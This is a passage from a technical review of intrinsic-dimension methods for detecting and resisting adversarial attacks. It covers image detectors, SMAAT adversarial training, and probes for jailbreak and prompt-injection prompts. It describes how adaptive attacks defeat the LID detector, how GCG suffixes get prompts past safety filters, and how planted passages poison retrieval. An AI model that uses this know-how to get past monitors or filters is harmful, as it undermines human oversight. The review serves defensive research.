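4. Raise an alarm if the new estimate is below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values that clean images produce.

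For CIFAR-10, Razmjoo and colleagues reduced the gradients to ten dimensions with PCA and used the maximum-likelihood estimator with ten neighbours. For COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they used TwoNN without this reduction. GradID detected the following shares of adversarial images:

| Dataset | Fast gradient | PGD | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 92.7% | 100.0% |
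| COCO | 93.9% | 95.3% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 87.6% |

The DeepFool attack searches for the shortest path across the decision boundary. The detection rates are far higher than those the team lists for ten other detectors, but that comparison is hard to check because the paper attributes the other detectors' figures to a 2019 work, and most of those detectors date from 2022 or later.

A loss gradient depends on a label as well as an input. Razmjoo and colleagues define the loss with the true label, and their algorithm for single inputs takes an image and its label y*. The algorithm does not compute y*, and the true label is unknown when the detector is in use.

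The length of an adversarial image's gradient depends heavily on the label used to compute it. By the earlier formula, (p − y)hᵀ, the length of the final layer's gradient is the length of p − y times the length of the activation h. If a network gives a natural image a probability of 0.99 for the right class and 0.01 for one other class, the length of p − y is 0.014. For an adversarial image with 0.99 for the wrong class and 0.01 for the right one, the length is 1.4 with the true label, about 100 times as large, but 0.014 with the predicted label.

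With the true label, the gradient therefore shows whether the network is wrong, but anyone who has that label can learn the same thing by comparing it with the prediction. This comparison catches every successful attack, and its only false alarms are natural images that the network misclassifies. If the experiments followed the published definition, the detection rates in the table do not show how well GradID would work with predicted labels, which are the only ones available in practice. This is much less of a problem in federated learning, because the clients have labels for their own data.

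By construction, about 20% of clean images fall outside the 10th and 90th percentiles, so GradID would flag them as attacks. Razmjoo and colleagues report the share of attacks detected on CIFAR-10 and COCO but no false-alarm rate. GradID detects far more attacks than flagging 20% of all inputs at random, which would catch 20% of attacks, but a false alarm on one in five clean images would make it impractical for most uses.

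The rule for single inputs also does not test the premise that adversarial gradients have a lower dimension, because it raises an alarm if the estimate moves far enough up or down. One distant gradient can easily raise a TwoNN estimate. If its two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.00 and 1.01, its own estimate is 1/ln 1.01, or about 100. Adding it to 50 points with an average estimate of 10 raises the average to 11.8.

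Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested attacks that took no account of the detector.

### Attacks on the LID detector

Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about their detector. They modified the Carlini–Wagner attack to lower the LID estimate as well as fool the network, and ran it on 1,000 natural images from each dataset. Against a detector that used only the layer before softmax, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. Against the full detector, it failed every time. They concluded that taking LID into account did not help the attacker.

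In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained these failures differently. They examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference that year, including the LID detector, and found that seven looked strong mainly because they obstructed the gradients that attacks use to search for adversarial examples. An attack that fails for this reason does not show that no adversarial examples exist.

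An LID estimate depends on which natural images are the input's nearest neighbours. Those neighbours change as the input moves, so the gradient computed from the current neighbours is a poor predictor of how the estimate will change.

The 95% failure rate should have raised suspicion, because the Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. In principle, it could turn a photograph of a cat into an ordinary photograph of a dog, which the network would classify as a dog and the detector should pass. The attack failed so often because its optimization got stuck before reaching such a solution.

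Athalye and colleagues then tested the detector with high-confidence adversarial examples made against the CIFAR-10 classifier without using the detector. Changes of at most 0.015 per colour value, about half the usual limit, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these examples as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified test images.

Their summary of results lists 5% for this defence, at a limit of 0.031. The 5% may come from counting detected examples as failed attacks, since 98% of 97% is 95%, but that would not explain the different limit. By either figure, the detector gave almost no protection.

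Ma and colleagues replied that they had not intended LID as a defence. Their paper states that its main goal is to characterise adversarial examples, and it leaves attack confidence to future work. The reply is fair on security, although the paper also presented its informed-attacker test as evidence of robustness. It is less convincing as support for LID as a description of adversarial examples. If LID were high for adversarial examples in general, high-confidence ones should have stood out too. Athalye and colleagues therefore asked whether high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. Because the detector combines many layers, an example that evades it may still have unusual LID at some of them, but it lacks the pattern the detector learned.

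### What happens as attack confidence rises

The detectors that Athalye and colleagues fooled had learned from other kinds of examples. Lu and colleagues asked whether training on high-confidence examples would fix the problem. They used the networks from the original LID experiments, with 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, and trained and tested each detector on the same attack at the same confidence κ. They also trained detectors on a mixture of all five confidence levels. The results for Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 were:

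| Confidence κ | AUC, trained on same κ | Detected, trained on same κ | AUC, trained on mixture | Detected, trained on mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89% | 84.2% | 45% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65% | 83.2% | 43% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43% | 82.2% | 43% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43% | 82.0% | 44% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40% | 82.1% | 42% |

Detection fell from 89% to 40% even though the detector was trained on the same kind of example it was tested on. An AUC of 83% means the estimates were still somewhat informative, but Lu and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate for these detection rates.

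Training on the mixture gave the detector five times as many adversarial examples, but it did much worse on low-confidence attacks and about the same on high-confidence ones. This is likely because logistic regression has only one weight per layer. In the simplified softmax example, a low-confidence attack raises LID and a high-confidence attack leaves it near the natural value, so no single weight for that layer suits both. A random forest might do better on the mixture, but Lu and colleagues did not try one.

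Adversarial examples could also evade the detector without high confidence. The elastic-net attack penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, which tends to concentrate the changes in fewer places. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 43% or 65% of these examples, depending on the rule used to choose among the perturbations the attack found, compared with 89% of the Carlini–Wagner examples at the same setting.

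Lu and colleagues also claim that LID is ineffective against adversarial examples made on a different network, but their CIFAR-10 results are poor evidence for this. The detector flagged only 1% to 23% of the transferred images, while the target network still classified 69% to 96% of them correctly. An altered image that the target network classifies correctly is not an adversarial example for that network, so leaving it unflagged is hardly a detection failure.

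Based on the published figures, about 16% of the Carlini–Wagner images fooled the CIFAR-10 network at κ = 40. It is fairer to count only those images, and the detector flagged about 38% of them, close to the 40% it caught when the attacker worked on the target network directly.

The claim therefore rests on the MNIST results, where high-confidence examples did transfer. At κ = 40, about 95% of the Carlini–Wagner images and 98% of the elastic-net images fooled the target. The detector flagged only 36% and 31% of all the images, compared with 49% and 46% when the attacks were made directly on the target. But at κ = 30, it flagged more Carlini–Wagner images after transfer (38%) than in the direct attack (31%). LID misses most of the transferred examples, but high confidence seems to explain more of this than the change of network.

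### When attacks are rare

Even a detector with good scores can be useless if attacks are rare. Let a be the share of inputs that are attacks, t the share of attacks that the detector catches and f the share of natural inputs that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Suppose a detector catches 92% of attacks, flags 5% of natural inputs and faces one attack in every 1,000 inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are natural. The detector raises 92 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 1.8% of its alarms, or one in 55, are real.

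On a balanced test set, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real, solely because the mix of inputs is different. With the earlier mix and a false-alarm rate of 20%, as GradID's percentiles imply, the share of real alarms would fall to 0.5%.

If one input in 1,000 is an attack and a detector catches every attack, its false-alarm rate must be no higher than about 0.1% for at least half of its alarms to be real. A small test cannot establish such a low rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 400 clean images, about as many as one of the multiLID tests could have included, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.75% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, only 12% of its alarms would be real. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean images without a single false alarm.

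How good these figures are depends on the consequences of an alarm. If an alarm only sends the input to a slower, more robust classifier, a false-alarm rate of 5% may be acceptable. An alarm on a natural image that the network has misclassified is also useful.

The detection rate can be misleading in a similar way, because an attacker may be able to try again. If the detector misses 8% of attacks, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 57% chance of getting at least one through.

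### What a credible test needs

Researchers testing a detector have to state what the attacker knows and may change. Athalye and colleagues recommend making a specific claim that others can check, such as a given accuracy against an attacker who has full access to the network and can perturb inputs up to a given size. For a detector, the claim should also include the false-alarm rate and the threshold, which the designers should fix before they see the test attacks.

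The attacker should know about the detector and adapt to it once its design is final. If the designers change the detector after a successful attack, they need a new attack on the new version. Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack has failed as a search:

- An attack with no limit on perturbation size succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
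- An attacker without access to the network's internals does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger permitted perturbation does not lead to more successes.

An evaluation should combine the results of several attacks image by image. If two attacks each defeat a detector on 40% of images, with no images in common, their average success rate is 40%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 80%.

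A test of a dimension-based detector should cover a range of attack confidences, include attacks that were absent from training, and count only altered images that fool the network. The clean group should include noisy images and natural images that the network misclassifies, and the reference batch should exclude the originals of attacked images. The test should also compare the detector with a simple distance to the nearest natural activations, because a detector that does no better than this gains nothing from estimating dimension.

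The test code also needs checking. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, found a bug in the evaluation of a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line of code reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. Errors can also make a defence look worse than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent* (2025) describes an attack that had apparently reduced another defence's accuracy to near zero. The attackers had not noticed that its perturbations were well over the permitted size.

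## Using dimension to decide where to train

Unlike a detector, adversarial training changes the network itself. It is one of the most effective defences known, but it is slow and often lowers accuracy on natural inputs. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of intrinsic dimension to choose the layer at which to make the adversarial examples.

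### What adversarial training costs

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on natural examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has made the worst change allowed:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its label, δ the perturbation, ℓ the loss and E the average over the training data. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. Each step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. With P steps, each weight update takes P + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of one. Altinisik and colleagues say that training with ten-step PGD takes about ten times as long as normal training.

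The benefit of adversarial training depends on the kind of network. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, a preprint of the same work, cite a gain of about 40 percentage points in robust accuracy for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with a loss of about 8 points on natural images. Encoder language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a text into vectors for classification or search, gain only about 10 points in robust accuracy on a set of news articles, but their accuracy on natural texts rises by about one point.

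Part of the proposed explanation is that off-manifold adversarial examples make a network robust, while on-manifold examples improve its accuracy on new natural data. The other part is that a perturbation is more likely to leave the manifold at layers where the data occupy fewer dimensions relative to the number of units.

### Choosing the layer

The method is called SMAAT, for scalable manifold aware adversarial training. It starts from a network that has already had ordinary training:

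1. Run the training data through the network and record one vector per input at every layer. For BERT and RoBERTa this is the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text.
2. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's vectors with TwoNN.
3. Pick the layer with the lowest estimate, or the latest such layer if there is a tie.
4. For each training example, compute the activation at that layer and use PGD to find a harmful perturbation of the activation.
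5. Train the layers that follow on the perturbed activations and keep the earlier layers frozen.

Step 4 saves compute because the perturbation enters at the chosen layer, so PGD needs gradients only from the output back to that layer. The activation below it stays the same from one PGD step to the next. In a network of 12 layers that each need the same compute, standard adversarial training with five PGD steps takes six rounds through all 12 layers, or 72 layer-rounds per update. If the perturbation enters just before the last layer, the five PGD steps take five layer-rounds and the update takes at most 12, for a total of at most 17, or 24% of the standard compute. Freezing the earlier layers reduces this further.

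Altinisik and colleagues also checked whether adversarial examples really leave the manifold at low-dimensional layers. They approximated each layer's manifold by a flat subspace, made up of just enough principal directions to reconstruct the natural activations within a tolerance. If z is an activation, scaled to zero mean and unit variance, and the columns of U are the chosen directions, the projection error is

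e = z − UUᵀz

The residual e is the part of z that lies outside the subspace. Researchers attacked the inputs of several networks and averaged the size of e at each layer.

In BERT and RoBERTa, the estimated dimension fell with depth and the projection error rose. In the three image classifiers and three decoder language models (text generators such as LLaMA-2), the dimension rose and the error fell, though in some of them the error peaked after a delay. SMAAT therefore perturbs the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa. For image classifiers and decoders it selects the first layer, so it is the same as standard adversarial training and offers no saving.

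This evidence uses the estimated dimension divided by the number of units, while the selection rule uses the estimated dimension itself. The difference doesn't matter in a transformer, where every layer has the same width, but it can reverse the choice of layer in a convolutional network. The first layer of a VGG network outputs 65,536 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image and the last convolutional block outputs 512, so if both had an estimated dimension of 20, the divided figure would be 128 times higher for the last block. Without the division, the rule could easily select a late layer, because the raw estimates for image classifiers tend to fall towards the output.

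Researchers perturbed activations before SMAAT. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* does so to protect against failures that no known input triggers, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* does so to remove harmful behaviour that survives fine-tuning. Altinisik and colleagues note that perturbing several layers makes decoders more robust in such work, which a rule for selecting a single layer doesn't explain.

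### Results on language models

The preprint compares SMAAT with several rivals. FreeLB++ is adversarial training at the first layer, and TMD is a defence that projects activations back onto an estimated manifold at the last layer. Each cell gives the percentage of natural texts classified correctly, followed by the average robust accuracy under three attacks that replace words with similar ones:

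| Network and data | Ordinary training | FreeLB++ | TMD | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 94.5 / 34.2 | 95.1 / 47.1 | 94.3 / 58.4 | 94.6 / 73.5 |
| BERT, film reviews | 92.2 / 8.7 | 93.2 / 32.6 | 92.2 / 38.9 | 92.2 / 67.4 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 97.0 / 8.0 | 95.6 / 10.6 | 95.2 / 35.4 | 97.0 / 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 94.7 / 30.5 | 95.6 / 55.8 | 95.0 / 59.7 | 94.6 / 76.9 |
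| RoBERTa, film reviews | 94.0 / 3.8 | 94.3 / 18.1 | 93.3 / 59.6 | 93.5 / 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 97.9 / 15.7 | 97.0 / 39.9 | 96.6 / 63.6 | 98.0 / 82.6 |

SMAAT had the highest average in every row and lost at most half a point of accuracy on natural texts. On news topics, however, a defence that randomly masks words did better against synonym substitution. For RoBERTa, it scored 81.9% and SMAAT scored 75.6%. The published version also concludes that robustness rises a lot while accuracy on natural texts stays about the same.

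Altinisik and colleagues also trained safety filters, which classify prompts to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. They attacked the filters with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends a string of 20 tokens chosen to get a harmful prompt past the filter. On a test set of 120 harmful prompts, filters with ordinary training caught none of the attacked prompts, while filters trained with SMAAT caught 97.5% to 100%. On a much larger set, SMAAT raised the share of attacked prompts caught from 0.3% to 96.8% for the RoBERTa filter, but only from 26.4% to 51.6% for BERT and from 6.5% to 39.5% for DistilBERT.

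A third test covered retrieval, in which a model looks up passages that a chatbot uses to answer a question. The attacker planted 50 passages designed to be retrieved. With ordinary training, the top ten results were free of planted passages for 26.1% of questions. FreeLB++ raised this to 51.7% and SMAAT to 85.7%, but SMAAT made retrieval from the clean collection slightly worse.

The preprint and the published paper give different figures for SMAAT's GPU time. According to the preprint, SMAAT needs only 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training. The published abstract describes a cut of 25–33%, which would leave 67–75%. The preprint's figure is more likely to be right because it fits the reported threefold speed-up and the layer count above, and the plain-language summary of *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* also describes "just a fraction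 of the GPU time".

### Other explanations for the gains

Because SMAAT freezes the layers below the perturbation, it retrains only BERT's final classifier in these experiments. Each text, whether ordinary or attacked, still produces the same activations as before, so all of the improvement must come from moving the classifier's decision boundary.

If that classifier is a single linear layer with two classes, the inner maximisation even has an exact answer. Write the score as w·h + b, where h is the activation, and let the label y be +1 or −1. A perturbation of L2 length ε can lower y(w·h + b) by at most ε‖w‖, so the training loss becomes

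ln(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b) + ε‖w‖))

This loss rewards a boundary that stays at least ε away from the training activations, and it has no term for the dimension of the data. SMAAT could therefore work simply because it widens the margin at the last layer. That would be useful and take little compute, regardless of what TwoNN measures.

Some of the gain may also come from making the attacks' search less effective. Word-substitution attacks choose words based on how the classifier's scores change, and retraining the classifier changes those scores. Testing on a fixed set of adversarial texts avoids this problem because it involves no search. On AdvGLUE, a benchmark of this kind, SMAAT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 45.1% for BERT and from 27.5% to 39.6% for RoBERTa. These gains of about 6 and 12 points are much smaller than the 39 to 69 points in the table, though the comparison is rough because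 the tasks differ. A better check would be to run the SMAAT version of BERT on the altered texts that fooled the ordinary version.

Altinisik and colleagues tested the link with dimension by perturbing different layers of BERT. Robust accuracy on Yelp reviews rose steadily as they moved the perturbation to later layers. But later layers in BERT also have lower estimated dimension, so either depth or dimension could explain the increase. They then perturbed only the last layer of an image transformer and of LLaMA-2, where estimated dimension is higher at the end, and found about the same robustness as with ordinary training. This is the best evidence for their account, because it shows that perturbing the last layer doesn't always help. But the networks and tasks compared are quite different, and Schulte and Rügamer's doubts about comparing estimates between layers apply to all these results.

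The inference from low dimension to off-manifold examples is also weak. If the data lie in a flat 20-dimensional subspace of a layer with 768 units, a random perturbation has, on average, 97.4% of its squared length off the manifold. Halving the dimension to 10 raises this to 98.7%. PGD perturbations aren't random, but the argument that low dimension leaves more room off the manifold applies to random directions, and for those the difference is negligible once the dimension is far below the width.

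An exact manifold would also rule out the reading that adversarial examples in the BERT results start on the manifold and leave it in later layers. A layer's manifold is the set of activations that the data manifold produces, so an altered text on the data manifold must have activations on the manifold of every later layer. An example that starts slightly off the manifold could move farther away. The rising projection error would therefore have to reflect this growing distance, which is expected because the attack has to change the output, or a flat subspace that fits the later layers badly.

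### Do the two kinds of example teach different things?

The premise goes back to 2019 work by David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele. They argued that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that some adversarial examples stay on it, and that these are errors on possible natural inputs. Training on the on-manifold examples should then improve accuracy in the same way as extra data. They thought a network could be both robust and accurate.

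*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* allows a more direct test, because it compares training on each kind. To stay near the manifold, the attacker finds the code from which an image generator reproduces the picture, and then perturbs the code instead of the pixels. The generator also receives the true label, which is meant to keep the picture in its class. The table gives accuracy in per cent on natural images and under each attack:

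| Data | Training | Natural | Ordinary PGD | On-manifold PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | On ordinary PGD examples | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | On on-manifold examples | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | On both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | On ordinary PGD examples | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet | On on-manifold examples | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
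| ImageNet | On both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

The claim that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness holds only for off-manifold attacks. Training on ordinary PGD examples protected the networks well against ordinary PGD but poorly against on-manifold attacks, and training on on-manifold examples gave no protection against ordinary PGD.

The claim about accuracy had less support. On-manifold training raised accuracy by 3.4 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12.9 on CIFAR-10, a larger drop than ordinary adversarial training caused. On MNIST it made almost no difference. A poor generator may have caused the CIFAR-10 drop, since the network would be learning from badly reproduced images. If so, the benefit depends on the generator.

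The study's main finding, that on-manifold attacks succeed more often, also needs some qualification. Against networks with ordinary training, they succeeded more often on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST or ImageNet. The gap is large only for networks trained against ordinary PGD, and that training favours the on-manifold attack. The on-manifold attack also has no limit on how far it can change the pixels.

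A second experiment did limit the perturbation's L2 length, and confined it to the directions in which images of the class vary most or to those in which they vary least. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, accuracy fell to 12% when the attacker could use the top 500 directions, to 22% with the bottom 500, and to about 5% under an unrestricted attack. For an adversarially trained network, the printed figures are 66.4% for the top 1,000 directions and 58.7% for the bottom 1,000, which would make the attack along the bottom, off-manifold directions the stronger one. The opposite conclusion appears in the paper's text, so the two numbers may have been swapped. Counting 500 directions as "on-manifold" is also generous, because the estimated intrinsic dimension of the images is below 50.

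The study also offers an explanation for why protection fails to carry over, using normally distributed data, for which the best solution has a formula. Adversarial training acts as if the data had more variance than they do. In a direction with variance λ, it multiplies the variance by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ))

where a larger L means a smaller perturbation. With L = 10, the factor is 1.2 for a direction with variance 1 and 13.7 for one with variance 0.01. Ordinary adversarial training therefore mostly prepares a network for changes in directions in which the data hardly vary. On-manifold training widens the main directions and leaves the rest alone. The variances of adversarial examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 changed in the same way.

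### Projecting inputs back onto the data

Some defences try to remove the off-manifold part of an attack before the network classifies the input. They learn an approximate manifold, often with an image generator, and replace each input or activation with a nearby point on it. TMD does this for text. In the results above, it raised RoBERTa's robust accuracy on film reviews from 3.8% to 59.6%, with a loss of 0.7 points on natural texts. *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, by Li, Yin and colleagues, develops the idea further for images.

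Projection can't remove an on-manifold attack, however good the manifold model, because it leaves points already on the manifold unchanged. Suppose a defence deleted everything outside the top 500 directions without otherwise affecting the CIFAR-10 network's predictions. Accuracy under attack would rise from about 5% to about 12%, because the attacker could still use those 500 directions. A real defence would be harder to build, since the directions in that experiment depend on the true class.

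Projection may still force the attacker to make larger changes. In the autoencoder experiments by Shamir and colleagues, on-manifold attacks needed perturbations several times as long. That would be useful, but testing for it requires letting the attacker search along the defender's own manifold. An imperfect manifold model also causes errors, which is how Altinisik and colleagues explain TMD's lower scores.

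### Training for low dimension

SMAAT measures dimension but does not try to change it. If low dimension itself makes networks robust, as the correlation for class regions might suggest, one could train networks to lower it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained networks for lower-dimensional activations or class regions and then measured robust accuracy under strong attacks.

Squeezing activations into fewer dimensions might make a network easier to fool. In the most closely related experiment, Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The number of principal directions needed for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6. Attacks also followed the overlap between class directions more closely, with the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other classes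 rising from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows a change in how the attacks work, but the researchers do not report whether the attacks succeeded more often.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) keeps only the top principal components of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's final features and measures natural and robust accuracy for different numbers of components. It removes the other components after training, so the results can show how many directions the classifier relies on, but not what a network would learn if training pushed it to use fewer.

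A penalty on activations would be easy to add, because the participation ratio of a batch has a gradient that training can follow. But the network could lower the ratio by stretching one direction and keeping all the weak ones, which wouldn't remove any direction that an attacker might use. A penalty on class regions would take more compute, because estimating their dimension requires fresh samples from gradient ascent as the network changes. It could easily take more compute than the adversarial training it was meant to replace.

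## Measuring dimension in language models

Attacks on chatbots seldom look like the small perturbations that fool image classifiers. A jailbreak is a prompt, sometimes a page of role-play, that tries to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for someone else. Most jailbreaks have no original to compare them with, as adversarial images do, so researchers mostly compare separate collections of attack prompts and benign prompts, which may also differ in topic, length and style.

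### Two clouds of points

A layer of a language model produces one activation per token, so even a single prompt forms a cloud of points. Researchers can estimate the dimension of each prompt's cloud, or they can keep only the last token's activation from each of many prompts and estimate the dimension of the cloud those activations form.

Shuffling the words of a text has opposite effects on the two clouds. Viswanathan and colleagues took 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a large collection of articles, code and web pages. They cut one text into equal blocks and shuffled them, reducing the block size from 256 tokens to one. The peak estimated dimension of the token cloud rose as the blocks got smaller. Full shuffling also raised the average over all the texts. In a separate test on Wikipedia articles, they kept the word order but replaced some words with random ones. Replacing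 10% was enough to raise the estimate, and the rise levelled off at around 40% to 60%.

For last tokens, they ran a simplified version of an experiment by Emily Cheng and colleagues. They took a passage of about 20 tokens from each text and recorded the final token's activation, first with the passage intact and then with it shuffled. This time the activations from shuffled passages had the lower dimension. Typical estimates were around 40 for last tokens, compared with around 10 for the tokens of one prompt.

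Viswanathan and colleagues argue that shuffling raises the dimension of the token cloud by removing shared meaning, since tokens with related meanings vary in fewer directions. They also use this loss to explain why the dimension of the last-token cloud falls, but the same cause can't easily have both effects. A simpler explanation for the fall is that the last activation partly summarises the passage, and intelligible passages are about many different things. A model can extract less from shuffled text, so the last activations have fewer ways to differ.

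An attack that appends meaningless tokens might therefore raise the dimension of each prompt's token cloud and lower the dimension of the last-token cloud.

### Dimension and surprise

Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the dimension of the token cloud at every layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. They used GRIDE, which compares distances to nearer and farther neighbours. The estimates rose to a peak in the early to middle layers and then fell, though for one text in OPT the peak came later, around layer 20 of 32.

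Texts with a higher estimated dimension were also harder for the model to predict. The measure of this is average surprisal:

surprisal = −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_i | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Surprisal correlated with the logarithm of the dimension in all four models, starting in the early layers. In OPT, the rank correlation was 0.69 or 0.73, depending on which neighbours GRIDE used. Earlier results for last-token clouds were much less consistent, at 0.51, 0.13 and −0.46 with different estimators and collections, and only the first was statistically significant.

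The proposed explanation starts at the output. The last layer's activations determine the logits by a linear map, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token. Suppose the model's predictions are spread evenly over all possible ways of dividing the probability among K tokens. This set has K − 1 dimensions, and the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how undecided they are, is

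1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

The average is 1.9 for 10 tokens and 4.2 for 100, so in this case uncertainty grows with dimension.

Multiplying all the logits by ten lowers the entropy of the predictions by making them far more certain, but doesn't change the logits' estimated dimension. In Llama 3, the correlation between the dimension of the logits and the entropy was 0.6. When the team instead decoded predictions from the intermediate layers, they found a correlation of about −0.5 near layer 20, which they don't explain.

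### A probe for malicious prompts

If attacks change the geometry of the token cloud, a monitor could flag them before the model writes anything. Viswanathan and colleagues tested this on three public collections of attacks, which they call MALICIOUS, JAILBREAK and ATTACK. They kept prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens and used 3,000 attack prompts and 3,000 benign ones. They estimated the dimension of each prompt's token cloud at every layer of Llama 3, then trained a logistic regression on the estimates.

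They compared this probe with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two language models that serve as safety filters, and with a second probe that uses the entropy of each layer's decoded predictions. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Collection | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard | Entropy probe | Dimension probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | 58 | 64 | 96 | 94 |
| JAILBREAK | 52 | 53 | 65 | 92 |
| ATTACK | 67 | 80 | 98 | 90 |

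The dimension probe's lead over the safety filters is weak evidence about which would work better in practice, because the probe was trained on 80% of the same collection it was tested on, while the filters are general tools for recognising harmful requests. The entropy probe is a fairer comparison, and it did better than the dimension probe on two of the three collections.

Viswanathan and colleagues do not report whether malicious prompts had higher or lower dimension than benign ones. High accuracy can't show which, as with the LID detector for images, and neither does the link with surprisal. A jailbreak containing gibberish should be hard to predict and so have a high dimension, but fluent role-play could be easier to predict than the average web page. The probe transferred fairly well between collections, especially when trained on MALICIOUS or ATTACK, so the difference probably has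 something in common across them.

It is also unclear which layers differ most. On ATTACK, probe accuracy rose quickly as the team added early layers and passed 85% by the middle of the network. But estimates at neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the later layers alone might have done just as well.

The team limited prompt length but didn't match it between the two groups, so differences in token count could have affected the estimates. A further test used narrow length ranges, which greatly reduced this possible effect. The dimension probe's accuracy on ATTACK was still 88% to 89% in every range from 100 to 500 tokens, and on MALICIOUS it rose from 79% for the shortest prompts to 91%. Length therefore can't explain the whole result for these two collections.

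The JAILBREAK results are more puzzling. The dimension probe scored 92% in the main test but only 59% to 68% on the shorter prompts, while the entropy probe scored 65% in the main test and 88% to 98% on the shorter prompts. Either the long prompts in this collection are unusual or one of the tables has the two probes' results swapped.

Topic is a bigger problem, because the benign texts for ATTACK came from the Pile and the probe could succeed by distinguishing chatbot instructions from ordinary documents. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tests a detector that uses trends in entropy across layers. It separated harmful prompts well from routine requests to an assistant, but the separation shrank when the benign prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmless requests touch on subjects such as crime and drugs. Dimension may well have the same weakness, but nobody seems to have tested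 it on benign prompts of this kind.

### CurvaLID: prompts as neighbours of other prompts

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, do report a direction. The average LID was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones. But these figures don't describe the activations of the model under attack. They come from a separate small network, which the team trained as follows:

1. Convert each word of a prompt to a vector with RoBERTa, and pad all prompts to the same length.
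2. Train a small convolutional network on benign prompts only. Its task is to tell which of four collections a prompt comes from.
3. Take the 128 numbers from the layer before the output as the prompt's position, and estimate LID from its distances to neighbouring prompts. Yung and colleagues call this PromptLID.
4. Measure how sharply the direction changes from word to word in the two convolutional layers.
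5. Train another small network to classify prompts as benign or adversarial from PromptLID and the two averages from step 4.

Step 3 uses the method of moments, which compares the mean neighbour distance with the largest. The printed definition has an extra factor equal to the number of neighbours, but the pseudocode has the usual formula. Neither specifies the set of prompts from which the neighbours are drawn.

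The measure in step 4 is TextCurv. For consecutive word vectors u and v at an angle θ, it is

TextCurv = θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖)

TextCurv depends on both the vectors' changes of direction and their length. Doubling every vector doubles TextCurv, whereas doubling the size of a real curve halves its curvature. With RoBERTa, TextCurv averaged 0.63 for benign prompts and 0.88 for adversarial prompts in the first convolutional layer. The gap was only about 10% for the word vectors before the network had processed them.

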